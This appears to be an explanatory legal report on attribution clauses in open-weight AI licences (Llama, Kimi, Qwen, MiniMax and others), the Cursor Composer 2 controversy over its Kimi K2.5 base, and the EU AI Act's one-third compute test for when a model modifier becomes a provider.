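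None of these arguments would necessarily protect a developer who clicked "I Accept". People can make contracts about things that copyright does not protect, and Meta, which could have kept the weights private, offered access in return for promises. The lack of a signature mainly helps those who got the weights or outputs from someone else. Whether a model distilled from Llama is a derivative work matters for copyright, but a contract claim does not depend on it because the naming rule expressly covers outputs.

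### Copyright

Unlike a contract claim, a copyright claim would allow Meta to pursue people who never accepted the agreement, and to send a takedown notice to a host such as Hugging Face without first going to court.

It is uncertain whether Meta has any copyright in Llama's weights, because US copyright law requires a human author. People choose the training data and design the training process, but an algorithm sets the individual weights. Meta's code and documentation have human authors, but a developer can usually publish a derivative model without copying either. Meta's copyright claim is weakest for a model trained only on Llama's outputs, because that model need not contain any of Llama's weights.

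Jewitt and colleagues consider the law more settled for applications that include a model. They compare models to software components, for which courts have enforced open-source terms as conditions of copyright. The comparison assumes that weights have the same protection as code, which Henderson and Lemley dispute.

Even with a valid copyright, Meta would need to show that the naming duty is a condition of the licence and not just a promise. A developer who breaks a condition is copying without a licence and may infringe copyright, while breaking a promise generally leaves Meta with only a contract claim. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court treated the attribution terms of an open-source licence as conditions, partly because the licence gave permission "provided that" users followed them. Section 1.a of the Llama agreement grants rights without such words, and a later section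 says the developer "shall" follow the naming rule. That wording makes the duty look more like a promise, though a court would consider the whole agreement.

### Trademark

Trademark law mostly helps Meta act against someone who calls an unrelated model "Llama" and confuses buyers. It is less useful against a developer who leaves the word out, because that developer has not used the mark.

Meta could argue instead that the developer is selling Meta's work as its own, which lawyers call reverse passing off. The US Supreme Court narrowed such claims in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), holding that the "origin" of goods means the producer of the physical goods on sale, not the author of the ideas or content in them. Larkspur would argue that it is the producer of Lark, regardless of who trained the underlying model.

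### Termination

Meta can terminate the agreement without going to court if a developer breaches any term. The developer must then delete the Llama Materials and stop using them. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* shows that the termination clause is the same in both versions. The clause gives no grace period for correcting a mistake, but a naming breach does not end the agreement automatically, so the developer keeps the licence until Meta terminates it.

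Terminating the licence is probably Meta's best threat against a company whose product runs on Llama. Changing a model's name is easy, but replacing the model could take months, and most companies would not want to test in court whether the licence is enforceable. If a company ignored the termination, though, Meta would have to rely on its contract and copyright claims.

Termination threatens a developer much less if it has already distilled Llama into a student model with its own weights. The developer would have to delete the Llama Materials, but not the student. The naming rule is also not among the sections that survive termination. Meta could still sue over the earlier breach, but as written, ending the agreement would end both the duty to call the student "Llama" and the trademark licence that allows it.

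### Who can act

Only Meta has clear rights under the agreement. A customer who bought Lark without knowing that it was built on Llama is not a party to Larkspur's agreement with Meta, which contains no promise to users that they will learn where a model came from. The customer could complain to Meta or look for a remedy in other law, but generally could not sue under the agreement. Nor, generally, could a competitor that follows the naming rule and loses business to a company that does not.

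Hugging Face can remove a model from its site without a lawsuit. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face staff took down a fine-tuned model that imitated Xi Jinping singing. They cited the licence of one of the projects it was built on and said that people were clearly using the model for political purposes. The case shows that a platform can act on an upstream licence, but the absence of "Llama" from a model's name would be a much less urgent reason to do so.

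Someone also has to notice the breach before Meta can act on it. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) analysed public code to link 12,180 GitHub repositories to the 3,988 Hugging Face models they depend on. Meta could use similar methods to look for unlabelled products, but they would not reveal a Llama fine-tune that Larkspur ran on its own servers and sold as Lark. Large companies may follow the licence anyway, since their lawyers check such terms whether or not anyone enforces them. Anonymous uploaders have much less to lose from a breach, and Meta has less reason to pursue them.

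## What do other open-weight licences require, and did Cursor meet Kimi's terms?

Many open-weight licences require less public credit than Llama's. Under MIT and Apache 2.0, a company can sell a product built on someone else's model without telling its users. Other licences require a credit line, some from everyone who releases a product and some only from large businesses. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 requires credit only above a size threshold. It drew wide attention in March 2026, when Cursor launched its Composer 2 model without saying that it was built on Kimi. Cursor admitted the omission. Nobody has shown that Cursor broke the licence, because Moonshot said it had authorised the use.

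### Notices that stay with the files

The MIT licence only requires notices to stay with copies of the model. The Chinese laboratory Zhipu released its GLM-5 model under this licence. Larkspur has to include Zhipu's notice if it fine-tunes GLM-5 and publishes the weights, but not if it only hosts the model.

Apache 2.0 adds some requirements for people who redistribute the files, such as marking the ones they have changed, but it doesn't require credit where customers would see it either. Google chose it for Gemma 4 in 2026, and Alibaba has used it for most of its open Qwen models since Qwen3. The developers of many Korean models built on Qwen therefore probably don't have to credit it where customers would see it.

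Google's own terms for Gemma models up to Gemma 3 cover more ways of building on a model. Offering a hosted service counts as distribution, and a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma counts as a derivative. Distributors must supply a copy of the terms and pass on Google's use restrictions. But they don't have to show a badge or a line in the interface, and hosted services don't have to include the notice file.

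Cognition, which makes Windsurf, said that it had built its SWE-1.5 coding model on "a strong open-source model", but did not name it. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026), a blog post on Cursor and its rivals, reports that outside developers believe the base is Zhipu's GLM-4.6, which has a standard MIT licence. If they are right, Cognition could leave out the name without breaching the licence, however large Windsurf became.

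### Credit lines

Stability AI, which makes image generators, requires anyone who distributes its models or offers a product that uses them to display the words "Powered by Stability AI". Its Community License accepts the same five locations as Meta's. The licence, and so its credit requirement, covers only people and companies with less than $1 million in annual revenue. Larger businesses have to negotiate an enterprise licence, and the public can't see whether those contracts require credit.

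Alibaba's older Qwen licence, which covers Qwen2.5-72B, requires "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the product documentation. This requirement applies to anyone who uses the model or its outputs to make or improve an AI model and then releases that model. Like Llama's naming rule, it covers distillation. A company that only runs Qwen2.5-72B behind its own chatbot hasn't made a new model, so it doesn't have to include the credit line.

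The Chinese company MiniMax went further with its M2.5 model in February 2026. It added a sentence to the MIT licence that requires any commercial product using the model to display "MiniMax M2.5" prominently in its user interface. The requirement applies regardless of the company's size or number of customers.

| Licence and example | Words the public must see | Who must show them | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
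| MIT (GLM-5) | None | Nobody | Notice in copies only |
| Apache 2.0 (Gemma 4, Qwen3) | None | Nobody | Notices in copies only |
| Gemma terms (Gemma 3) | None | Nobody | Terms and notice go to recipients |
| Stability AI Community License | "Powered by Stability AI" | Anyone who distributes a model or offers a product using one | Website, interface, blog post, about page or documentation |
| Qwen licence (Qwen2.5-72B) | "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" | Anyone who releases an AI model made or improved with Qwen | Product documentation |
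| Modified MIT (MiniMax M2.5) | "MiniMax M2.5" | Any commercial product | User interface |
| Modified MIT (Kimi K2.5) | "Kimi K2.5" | Commercial products above a size threshold | User interface |

### The Kimi clause

Moonshot wrote its clause for Kimi K2 in July 2025. That model's *Modified MIT License* adds one sentence to the ordinary MIT licence, and the K2.5 licence repeats the sentence with the newer model's name. A company that uses K2.5, or a derivative work of it, in a commercial product or service with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must "prominently display" the words "Kimi K2.5" on the product's user interface.

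Kimi's clause depends on use, so unlike the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, it can apply to a hosted product even if the company never distributes the weights. The credit must appear in the product, where an end user might see it, so an about page on a separate website would not satisfy the clause. A buyer who sees "Kimi K2.5" knows which release to look up if someone reports a flaw, whereas "Built with Llama" identifies only the model family. The licence doesn't define "prominently", but a label beside the model's name in a menu would probably qualify, while a line several clicks deep in the settings probably would not.

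Moonshot seems to apply the thresholds to each product rather than to the whole company. The clause refers to products or services "that have" the users or the revenue, so if Larkspur earns $50 million a month in total but only $5 million from Lark, it arguably doesn't have to mention Kimi in Lark. Most products built on Kimi K2.5 are presumably far below both thresholds, so the clause affects only those with the most users or revenue.

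The clause doesn't mention the model's outputs. If Larkspur trained a student model with fresh weights on Kimi's answers, Moonshot would have to argue that the student was a "derivative work", which is doubtful. The clause also doesn't restrict what the derivative is called, so "Composer 2" is an acceptable name.

Some open-source developers disliked the clause from the start. Maffulli (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, raised it on a mailing list about open-source licensing within days of Kimi K2's release. "Badgeware" is a mildly rude term for software whose licence requires users to display its author's name or logo. The size threshold is a separate problem, because the usual definition of open source forbids licences to discriminate between groups of users, and large companies are arguably such a group.

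### The launch of Composer 2

Cursor had avoided naming a base model before. After it released the first Composer in October 2025, someone asked Sasha Rush, its head of research, whether the model was a fine-tune of an open one, and he talked about reinforcement learning instead, according to *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2*. Composer 1.5 followed in February 2026 on the same undisclosed base.

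Cursor released Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. Its *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) called the model "frontier-level at coding" and attributed its gains to "our first continued pretraining run", which had given the company "a far stronger base" for reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining starts from an existing model, as a specialist would know, but the post didn't name that model's developer, and a reader could easily have assumed it was Cursor.

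Within hours, a developer who posts as Fynn had identified the base model by routing Cursor's requests through a debug proxy, a local program that relays an application's traffic and displays it. According to VentureBeat, the requests contained the model identifier kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast under the account name of Anysphere, Cursor's parent company. "kimi-k2p5" clearly refers to Kimi K2.5, and "rl" to reinforcement learning. The "0317" looks like a date two days before the launch. Fynn's post had 2.6 million views.

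Fynn also noted that Composer 1.5 had blocked this kind of interception, and thought Cursor had probably left the block out of Composer 2 by mistake. Cursor soon restored it. If it had been in place on 19 March, outsiders would have needed another clue, though Moonshot's own staff seem to have been looking too. Yulun Du, who leads pretraining there, commented publicly that the two models' tokenizers (the components that split text into pieces) were similar, and questioned whether Cursor was following the licence. Two other employees said Cursor was not authorised for this use. All three later deleted their posts.

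Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, quickly confirmed the connection, writing "Yep, Composer 2 started from an open-source base!", as Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports. He added that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model and Cursor's own training for the rest. That ratio matters under EU law, but the Kimi clause has no minimum share. Cursor maintained that it complied with the licence through the terms of its inference partner, Fireworks AI, which hosts models for others. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) also says that the commercial licence runs through Fireworks.

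On 20 March Moonshot's official Kimi account congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation, and that Cursor used the model through Fireworks' platform "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger said that not mentioning Kimi in the launch post was "a miss" and promised to fix this for the next model.

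Neither Sanger nor Robinson seems to have explained why Cursor left out Kimi's name. According to The Decoder, the most likely reason was that naming Kimi would have meant admitting that Cursor could not build its own frontier model. VentureBeat cited Cursor's valuation of nearly $30 billion, which rested partly on its status as an AI research company, and the sensitivity of using a Chinese base model. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses.

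### Was it a breach?

Cursor's launch post didn't name Kimi, and co-founder Sanger said it should have. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) also found no outside base model named in the launch materials. The Kimi licence requires a large enough product to display Kimi's name in its interface, but it doesn't require a launch post to mention Kimi, so Sanger apologised for an omission that the licence doesn't cover.

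On the published terms alone, the case against Cursor looks strong. Press reports put its revenue at more than $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is eight times the $20 million threshold. Cursor would struggle to argue that the relevant product is Composer 2 rather than the whole editor, because it sells Composer mainly as part of its subscriptions, and Composer would pass the threshold by itself if it accounted for only 12 percent of revenue. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* reports that the interface displayed no attribution to Kimi at the time.

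Cursor could also have argued that its training had changed the model so much that the result was no longer a derivative work. The same blog post treats this as an open legal question. The argument would be awkward, since Cursor started from Kimi's weights and the clause covers use of the original model as well as its derivatives. It is also uncertain whether a court would enforce such a clause, in Kimi's licence or in Llama's.

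What prevents a finding of breach is Moonshot's statement. The published licence is an offer to anyone who has no other arrangement with Moonshot. If Cursor had permission under a different contract, its duties depend on that contract, and neither company has published one. "Authorized commercial partnership" could describe several arrangements:

- Moonshot may have given Fireworks a commercial licence that lets Fireworks' customers use Kimi K2.5 without displaying its name. Cursor would then have complied from the first day.
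- Moonshot may have authorised Fireworks to host and train the model while leaving customers bound by the public clause. In that case Cursor was an authorised user and still owed the display.
- Cursor may have had its own agreement with Moonshot, with any terms the two of them chose.

The statement also doesn't say when the partnership began. The deleted posts suggest that some Moonshot employees knew of no permission on the day of the launch. This is weak evidence, since a researcher may well not know what the sales department has agreed with a hosting company, but the companies may have settled the matter afterwards. VentureBeat's article also leaves this unclear, saying first that the use was commercially licensed and later that Cursor may not originally have met the attribution requirements.

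### How a private agreement can replace public credit

A company that owns rights in a model can license it on more than one set of terms. Software companies have done this for decades, offering a program free under demanding conditions and selling exemptions to businesses that don't want those conditions. An attribution clause exists for the licensor's benefit, so the licensor can likewise waive it for a fee, as a favour, or in exchange for something such as a large hosting contract.

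Suppose Northlight releases Boreal under a clause like Kimi's, and Lark's revenue grows past $20 million a month. Larkspur must now display "Boreal" in Lark's interface. To avoid this, it pays Northlight $3 million a year for a licence without that requirement. Larkspur can then sell Lark without mentioning Boreal and without breaching its licence, but Lark's customers know no more about the base model than if Larkspur had ignored the clause.

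An outsider can't tell these two situations apart. A journalist who proves that Lark runs on Boreal, that Lark is above the threshold and that the interface doesn't mention Boreal still hasn't proved a breach, because the private contract may allow the omission. Only Northlight and Larkspur know whether it does, and Northlight has little reason to object in public to a paying partner.

If Cursor had no exemption on 19 March, Moonshot could still have granted one the next day or decided not to complain, with nearly the same effect as an earlier exemption. Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor and described the use as authorised, so it would find it difficult to sue over that launch.

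A size threshold makes such bargains more likely, because it applies the duty to the companies that can best afford to pay for an exemption. Moonshot has since moved further towards individual contracts. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) describes the licence for the company's next large model, released in July 2026. Moonshot no longer calls this a modified MIT licence. A business that offers models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. The older clause used the same figure, but the new one counts revenue over a whole year and across the whole corporate group. It clearly targets hosting companies like Fireworks. In each agreement, the two sides can privately settle what the host's customers must say about Kimi.

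### What Cursor disclosed afterwards

Cursor published the *Composer 2 Technical Report* later in March. The introduction describes continued pretraining without naming the base model, but the section on that training identifies it as Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. The report also explains that Cursor chose it by comparing candidate models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, on coding knowledge and on keeping track of a program's state, and by considering how efficiently each would run. This is more disclosure than any open-weight licence discussed here requires.

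Rush's blog post accompanying the report, *A technical report on Composer 2*, was more direct. It named Kimi K2.5 as the open base model in the opening paragraph and thanked the model's makers and Fireworks at the end. Cursor also updated its original launch post with a link to the report, but didn't add Kimi's name to the text, so anyone who reads only that post still won't learn it.

Cursor kept Sanger's promise when it released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026. It announced on its user forum, in a bullet point headed "Built on Kimi K2.5", that the new model started from the same Moonshot checkpoint as Composer 2. Cursor also states this on its product page. A customer who researches Composer 2.5 before buying can now find the base model's name in a minute or two.

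Someone who only uses the editor may never see the credit to Kimi. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026), a newsletter post, gives the model's label in Cursor's menu as "cursor-composer-2-5", and Cursor made this model the default, so many users would have had no reason to read about it. If the interface has no other credit, Composer 2.5 would still fall short of the published Kimi clause, which a forum post and a product page can't satisfy. In that case, Cursor might have a private exemption, or Moonshot might have chosen not to enforce the clause, but the public record doesn't show which.

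The more serious consequences for Cursor came from Congress. On 29 April 2026, the chairmen of two House committees opened an investigation into Airbnb and Anysphere over their use of Chinese models, which they called a threat to critical infrastructure (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). They were concerned about the model's origin, and a "Kimi K2.5" label in the interface would not have addressed that. A label might have drawn their attention sooner, which gives companies a reason to pay for an exemption from labelling.

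By November Cursor had told the committees that it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company in August. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) had reported in May that Cursor was already training a much larger replacement from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times the total compute. Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) reported that the new model has more than 1.5 trillion parameters and was pretrained on over 100,000 GPUs without the Kimi base. If that is accurate, Cursor will owe Moonshot no credit for the new model's weights. Customers will have to trust that the model was trained from scratch unless Cursor publishes enough about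 the training for others to check.

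## When does EU law treat a company that modifies a model as its provider?

A company that modifies a model usually doesn't become its provider under EU law. The European Commission treats the company as the provider only if the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Cursor's work on Composer 2 seems to have used well over a third, if its staff described the training accurately.

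### From the AI Act to the Commission's guidelines

Under Article 3 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many products. Article 53 requires the provider to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If Northlight releases Boreal in Europe, Northlight is its provider. The Act is much less clear about Larkspur, which trains Boreal further and sells the result as Lark.

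Two of the Act's recitals are relevant to Larkspur's position. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but create no duties by themselves. Recital 97 recognises that developers may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models into new ones. Recital 109 says the provider's duties after a modification should be limited to that modification. Neither recital explains how large the change has to be or states outright that the modifier has the duties.

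In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg consider a reading of recital 109 in which only the original provider has duties, even after another company modifies the model. Article 25, the Act's main rule on when responsibility passes to another company, gives this reading some support because it covers changes to high-risk AI systems but not to general-purpose models. Hacker and Holweg reject the reading largely because, if a company fine-tuned a powerful model on hate speech, the original developer might not know and nobody would have to assess the new risks. They conclude that some modifiers become providers, but accept that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

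The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) contain the test of significant change. The Commission borrowed the idea from EU product law, under which a heavily modified product may count as a new one. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission alone enforces these obligations and will follow its own interpretation.

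The test applies only to a company that is distinct from the original provider and is not acting on its behalf. If Northlight itself trains Boreal for longer, the Commission considers the result the same model, however much compute the extra training takes. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes an earlier Commission draft, from April 2025, under which a developer's changes to its own model could also have produced a distinct model above a certain amount of compute.

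It can even be unclear who modified the model. Suppose Larkspur fine-tunes Boreal through a service on Northlight's servers and never holds the weights. The Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who made the modification, so Northlight might count as the modifier rather than Larkspur.

### One third of the original compute

Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. If C is the compute that trained the original model and M the compute that went into modifying it, the Commission's indicative criterion is

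M > C / 3.

"Indicative" means that the criterion is evidence of a significant change but does not replace the test of whether the model changed significantly. A modifier above the threshold could argue that its model hardly changed, and the Commission could in principle treat a modifier below it as a provider.

The compute that counts toward M and C depends on the model. For most models, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models, it counts the cumulative compute behind the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples the developer later discarded, but excludes safety testing, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of up to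 30 percent.

A modifier often doesn't know C because many developers do not publish it. If the modifier cannot estimate C either, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold based on those it uses elsewhere. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission generally considers a model that produces language to be general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP.

| Original model | Modifier becomes a provider above |
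|---|---|
| Compute known, or possible to estimate | One third of the original compute |
| Compute unknown, model has systemic risk | One third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Compute unknown, any other model | One third of 10²³, about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The fixed thresholds are usually stricter than one calculated from the original model's actual training compute. If Northlight used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Boreal and tells Larkspur, Larkspur's threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Larkspur doesn't know this figure and Boreal has no systemic risk, the threshold is fifty times lower, so Larkspur has a good reason to ask Northlight how much compute it used.

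### A fine-tune of Llama 3.1 405B

For a large language model that uses all its parameters on every token (a word or piece of a word), the Commission accepts a standard estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how the parameters should change.

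Meta reported that it trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These figures are consistent, since 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) is about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

Now suppose Larkspur fine-tunes this model on 1 billion tokens of office correspondence, which would be a large collection for a small company. The estimate is

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP,

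or about 0.006 percent of Meta's total. A third of Meta's total is about 1.27 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To spend that much, Larkspur would have to train on about 5.2 trillion tokens, 5,200 times as many as it has.

The number of parameters cancels out because Larkspur trains the same model that Meta did. For a company that updates all of a model's weights, the criterion therefore amounts to a third of the original number of training tokens. Few companies have trillions of tokens they would want to add to a finished model.

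If Meta had kept its figures secret and Larkspur could not estimate them, the fixed threshold for models with systemic risk would apply. Larkspur would reach it after training on about 1.4 trillion tokens, still far more than an ordinary fine-tune uses.

The age of the base model complicates this example. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), who work in legal compliance, find it unclear what a company must do if it substantially modifies such a model before the original provider's deadline. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) similarly questions whether changes to an older model could forfeit the extra time.

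### Composer 2

Cursor's Lee Robinson said that Kimi K2.5 accounted for about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base model. The threshold for treating a modifier as a provider is a third of the base model's compute, so Cursor's training would be about nine times the threshold.

Robinson's figure was a rough one from a social media post, but even a large error would not change the answer. A modifier counts as the provider once the base model accounts for less than three-quarters of the total training compute, so Kimi's true share would have to be at least three times what Robinson said to alter the result.

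A more serious uncertainty is how to count the compute. Much of Cursor's training was reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at each task. Unless Kimi K2.5 is a model with systemic risk, only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts, and it is debatable whether the compute used to generate those attempts qualifies. But Cursor would have to exclude nearly 90 percent of its own compute to fall below the threshold.

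Cursor is a provider only if several other conditions are met. One is that Composer 2 is a general-purpose model, and Cursor could argue that a model built for coding is too narrow to qualify. The Commission's draft guidelines gave coding models as an example of narrow models. Hacker and Holweg criticised this because code controls everything from medical devices to trading systems. The final guidelines treat code as a kind of text and no longer list coding among their examples of narrow models, such as those for transcription, chess and weather forecasting. A model that can follow instructions in plain language and write software for any industry would probably count as general-purpose.

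To count as the provider, Cursor must also have placed the model on the EU market under its own name. Putting a model in an app that people in the EU can get counts as placing it on the market, and this applies to American companies like Cursor too. "Composer" is Cursor's own name for the model. Finally, Cursor must not have modified Kimi on Moonshot's behalf, and neither company's account suggests that it did.

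If all this is right, Composer 2 may even be a model with systemic risk. When a developer starts from existing weights, the Commission counts the compute used to train them toward the new model's cumulative total. On Robinson's figures, Composer 2's total is four times Kimi's, so it would pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold if training Kimi took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 32 billion parameters active at a time, Kimi would reach that after training on about 13 trillion tokens, fewer than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

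There seems to be no public decision on Cursor's status. When Composer 2 came out in March 2026, providers already had these duties, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August.

### Duties for the modification only

Following recital 109, the European Commission limits the technical documentation required of a modifier that becomes a provider to information about the modification, not the whole model. The copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the data used for the modification. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

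For Composer 2, Cursor would account for its own continued pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Moonshot would account for the data behind Kimi K2.5. This division is sensible because Cursor has no way of knowing what Moonshot trained on. It also gives a modifier narrower duties as a "provider" than a developer that trained its model from scratch. Whether the modifier's documentation must name the base model is a separate question.

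The limit does not help the modifier much if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must therefore notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the resulting model. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

### What stays below the line

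The table applies the criterion to several things Larkspur might do with Llama 3.1 405B.

| What Larkspur does | Compute | Share of the line |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a wrapper | No training | 0 |
| Quantizes the model | No training, only rounding | 0 |
| Merges two fine-tunes of it | About 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP of arithmetic | Effectively 0 |
| Trains an adapter on 1 billion tokens | At most 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | At most 0.02% |
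| Fine-tunes all weights on 1 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.02% |
| Continues pretraining on 1 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 19% |
| Continues pretraining on 5.2 trillion tokens | 1.27 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 100% |

Merging takes so little compute because it needs about six operations per weight, the same as training on a single token. In its guidelines, the Commission includes the compute that trained the original weights in the merged model's cumulative total, but it doesn't explain whether that compute also counts towards the modification. The answer makes no difference for a merge of two ordinary fine-tunes, because fine-tuning them took very little compute. It could matter if one of the merged models came from someone else's heavy continued pretraining.

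A company that sells a wrapper is the provider of an AI system, meaning the finished product with its interface, but not of the model inside it. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* also stresses that the system provider and the model provider can be different companies with different duties. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sells a chatbot platform under its own brand, using OpenAI's GPT-4 with custom prompts and a search of the customer's documents. The company concluded that the branding did not make it the provider of a general-purpose model, because its changes were so limited. It chose to keep technical documentation anyway.

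Article 25 makes a company responsible for a high-risk AI system if it puts its own name on the product, even if it developed none of it. Hacker and Holweg argue that the same should apply to general-purpose models, since the company is using its reputation to win trust in the same way. Under their proposal, a hypothetical Prompt Company that offered its staff a "PromptCompany-GPT" would become the model's provider. It would not if it used an invented name such as "UnicornGPT", because that name wouldn't suggest that the company had a stake in the model's development.

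This is the only argument here that would attach legal consequences to presenting another company's model as one's own, but it has weak support in the text. The Act's definition of a model provider requires the company to have named the model and also to have developed it or had it developed. The Commission did not adopt the analogy in its guidelines. Even if a court accepted the argument, Larkspur could sell a Boreal wrapper as "Lark" and rely on the exception for invented names.

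In one case, a wrapper company can become the model's provider without doing any training. If the original developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market, the Commission considers a company outside the EU the provider when it builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU. Northlight could therefore pass its duties to Larkspur by forbidding any use of Boreal in Europe, although Larkspur would then be breaking Northlight's terms. Meta's European restriction on its multimodal Llama models probably does not have this effect, because it exempts finished products.

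### Distillation into new weights

The guidelines contain no rule for a student model with its own weights. The Commission mentions distillation twice, once as a technique that a provider may use while developing a model, and once to exclude the teacher's training compute from the student's total.

If Larkspur trains a student model from scratch on Boreal's answers, the natural reading is that it has developed a new model, so the one-third criterion does not apply. Larkspur is then the provider if the student is a general-purpose model. The Commission would normally assume that it is if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP. A student with 8 billion parameters reaches that threshold after training on about 2.1 trillion tokens. Larkspur's duties would cover the entire model, because there is no earlier provider to share them with.

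Many student models will take too little compute to train to reach that threshold. Training the same 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 5 percent of the threshold. The Commission can still treat a small model as general-purpose if it is unusually capable. Hacker and Holweg would go further and presume that a student has the generality and capabilities of its teacher unless evidence shows otherwise. Their proposal is reasonable because distillation can produce a capable model with little of the compute that the Commission measures.

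If the student started from Qwen's weights, Larkspur has modified Qwen, and the threshold for treating Larkspur as the modified model's provider is a third of the compute used to train Qwen. Boreal's training compute is irrelevant, even if the student learned most of its useful behaviour from Boreal.

These rules can treat equal amounts of compute very differently. A company that uses slightly more than 10²³ FLOP to train a student model with fresh weights is probably a provider with full duties. If it uses the same amount to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B, it has no provider duties for the model, because that is only about 0.3 percent of the original compute.

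### Why compute, and what critics say

The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities, but one that companies can estimate fairly easily. It expects a modification above the compute threshold to change the model enough that regulators and customers need new information, and to involve enough data to justify a new copyright policy and training data summary.

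The Commission used a ratio to treat models of different sizes equally. Fine-tuning a 405-billion-parameter model takes about fifty times as much compute as fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on the same data. Under a fixed FLOP threshold, a company that fine-tuned the larger model could therefore count as a provider when a company that did much the same to the smaller model would not.

The European Commission set the threshold high deliberately. In its published answers to common questions, it wrote that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", so that most developers can build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. According to the guidelines, few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which is mainly forward-looking.

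The main objection is that a little training can do a lot of harm. Hacker and Holweg, writing about the April 2025 draft, cite research in which fine-tuning on a small dataset made a model misbehave on subjects well outside that data. Compute also doesn't measure changes made without training, such as a system prompt that tells a model to deceive people. They would keep the one-third threshold but add a structured risk check, and either could make the modifier a provider. A company would pass the check if it connected a model to its ordinary archives, but might not if it connected the model to a nuclear regulator's files.

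This approach would catch more of the dangerous modifications, but companies would lose the certainty that a single number gives them. Everyone who fine-tunes a model would have to make and defend a judgement about risk. The approach would do little for base-model disclosure, because a harmless fine-tune sold as an independent model would pass the check.

Endal and colleagues doubt that the criterion is practical, because downstream companies often can't get the figures they need from the original developer. In their account, a cautious company documents every modification as if it were a provider, while a more pragmatic one does so only if it has met the compute threshold or clearly changed the model's behaviour, generality or risks. The missing figures matter mostly to companies near the threshold. An ordinary fine-tune is so far below it that even a guess at the original compute would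 be enough to confirm this.

Another weakness appears when companies modify models that have already been modified. Suppose five companies train Boreal one after another, each using 30 percent of its original compute. Together they have used one and a half times as much compute as Northlight did, but none has crossed the threshold alone, and the guidelines have no rule for adding their compute together. The draft would have partly addressed this. According to Hacker and Holweg, a company would also have become a provider if its training pushed the combined total past 10²⁵ FLOP, which they welcomed as a way to stop developers from splitting the work to avoid the duties. The final rules on modifiers do not include that test.

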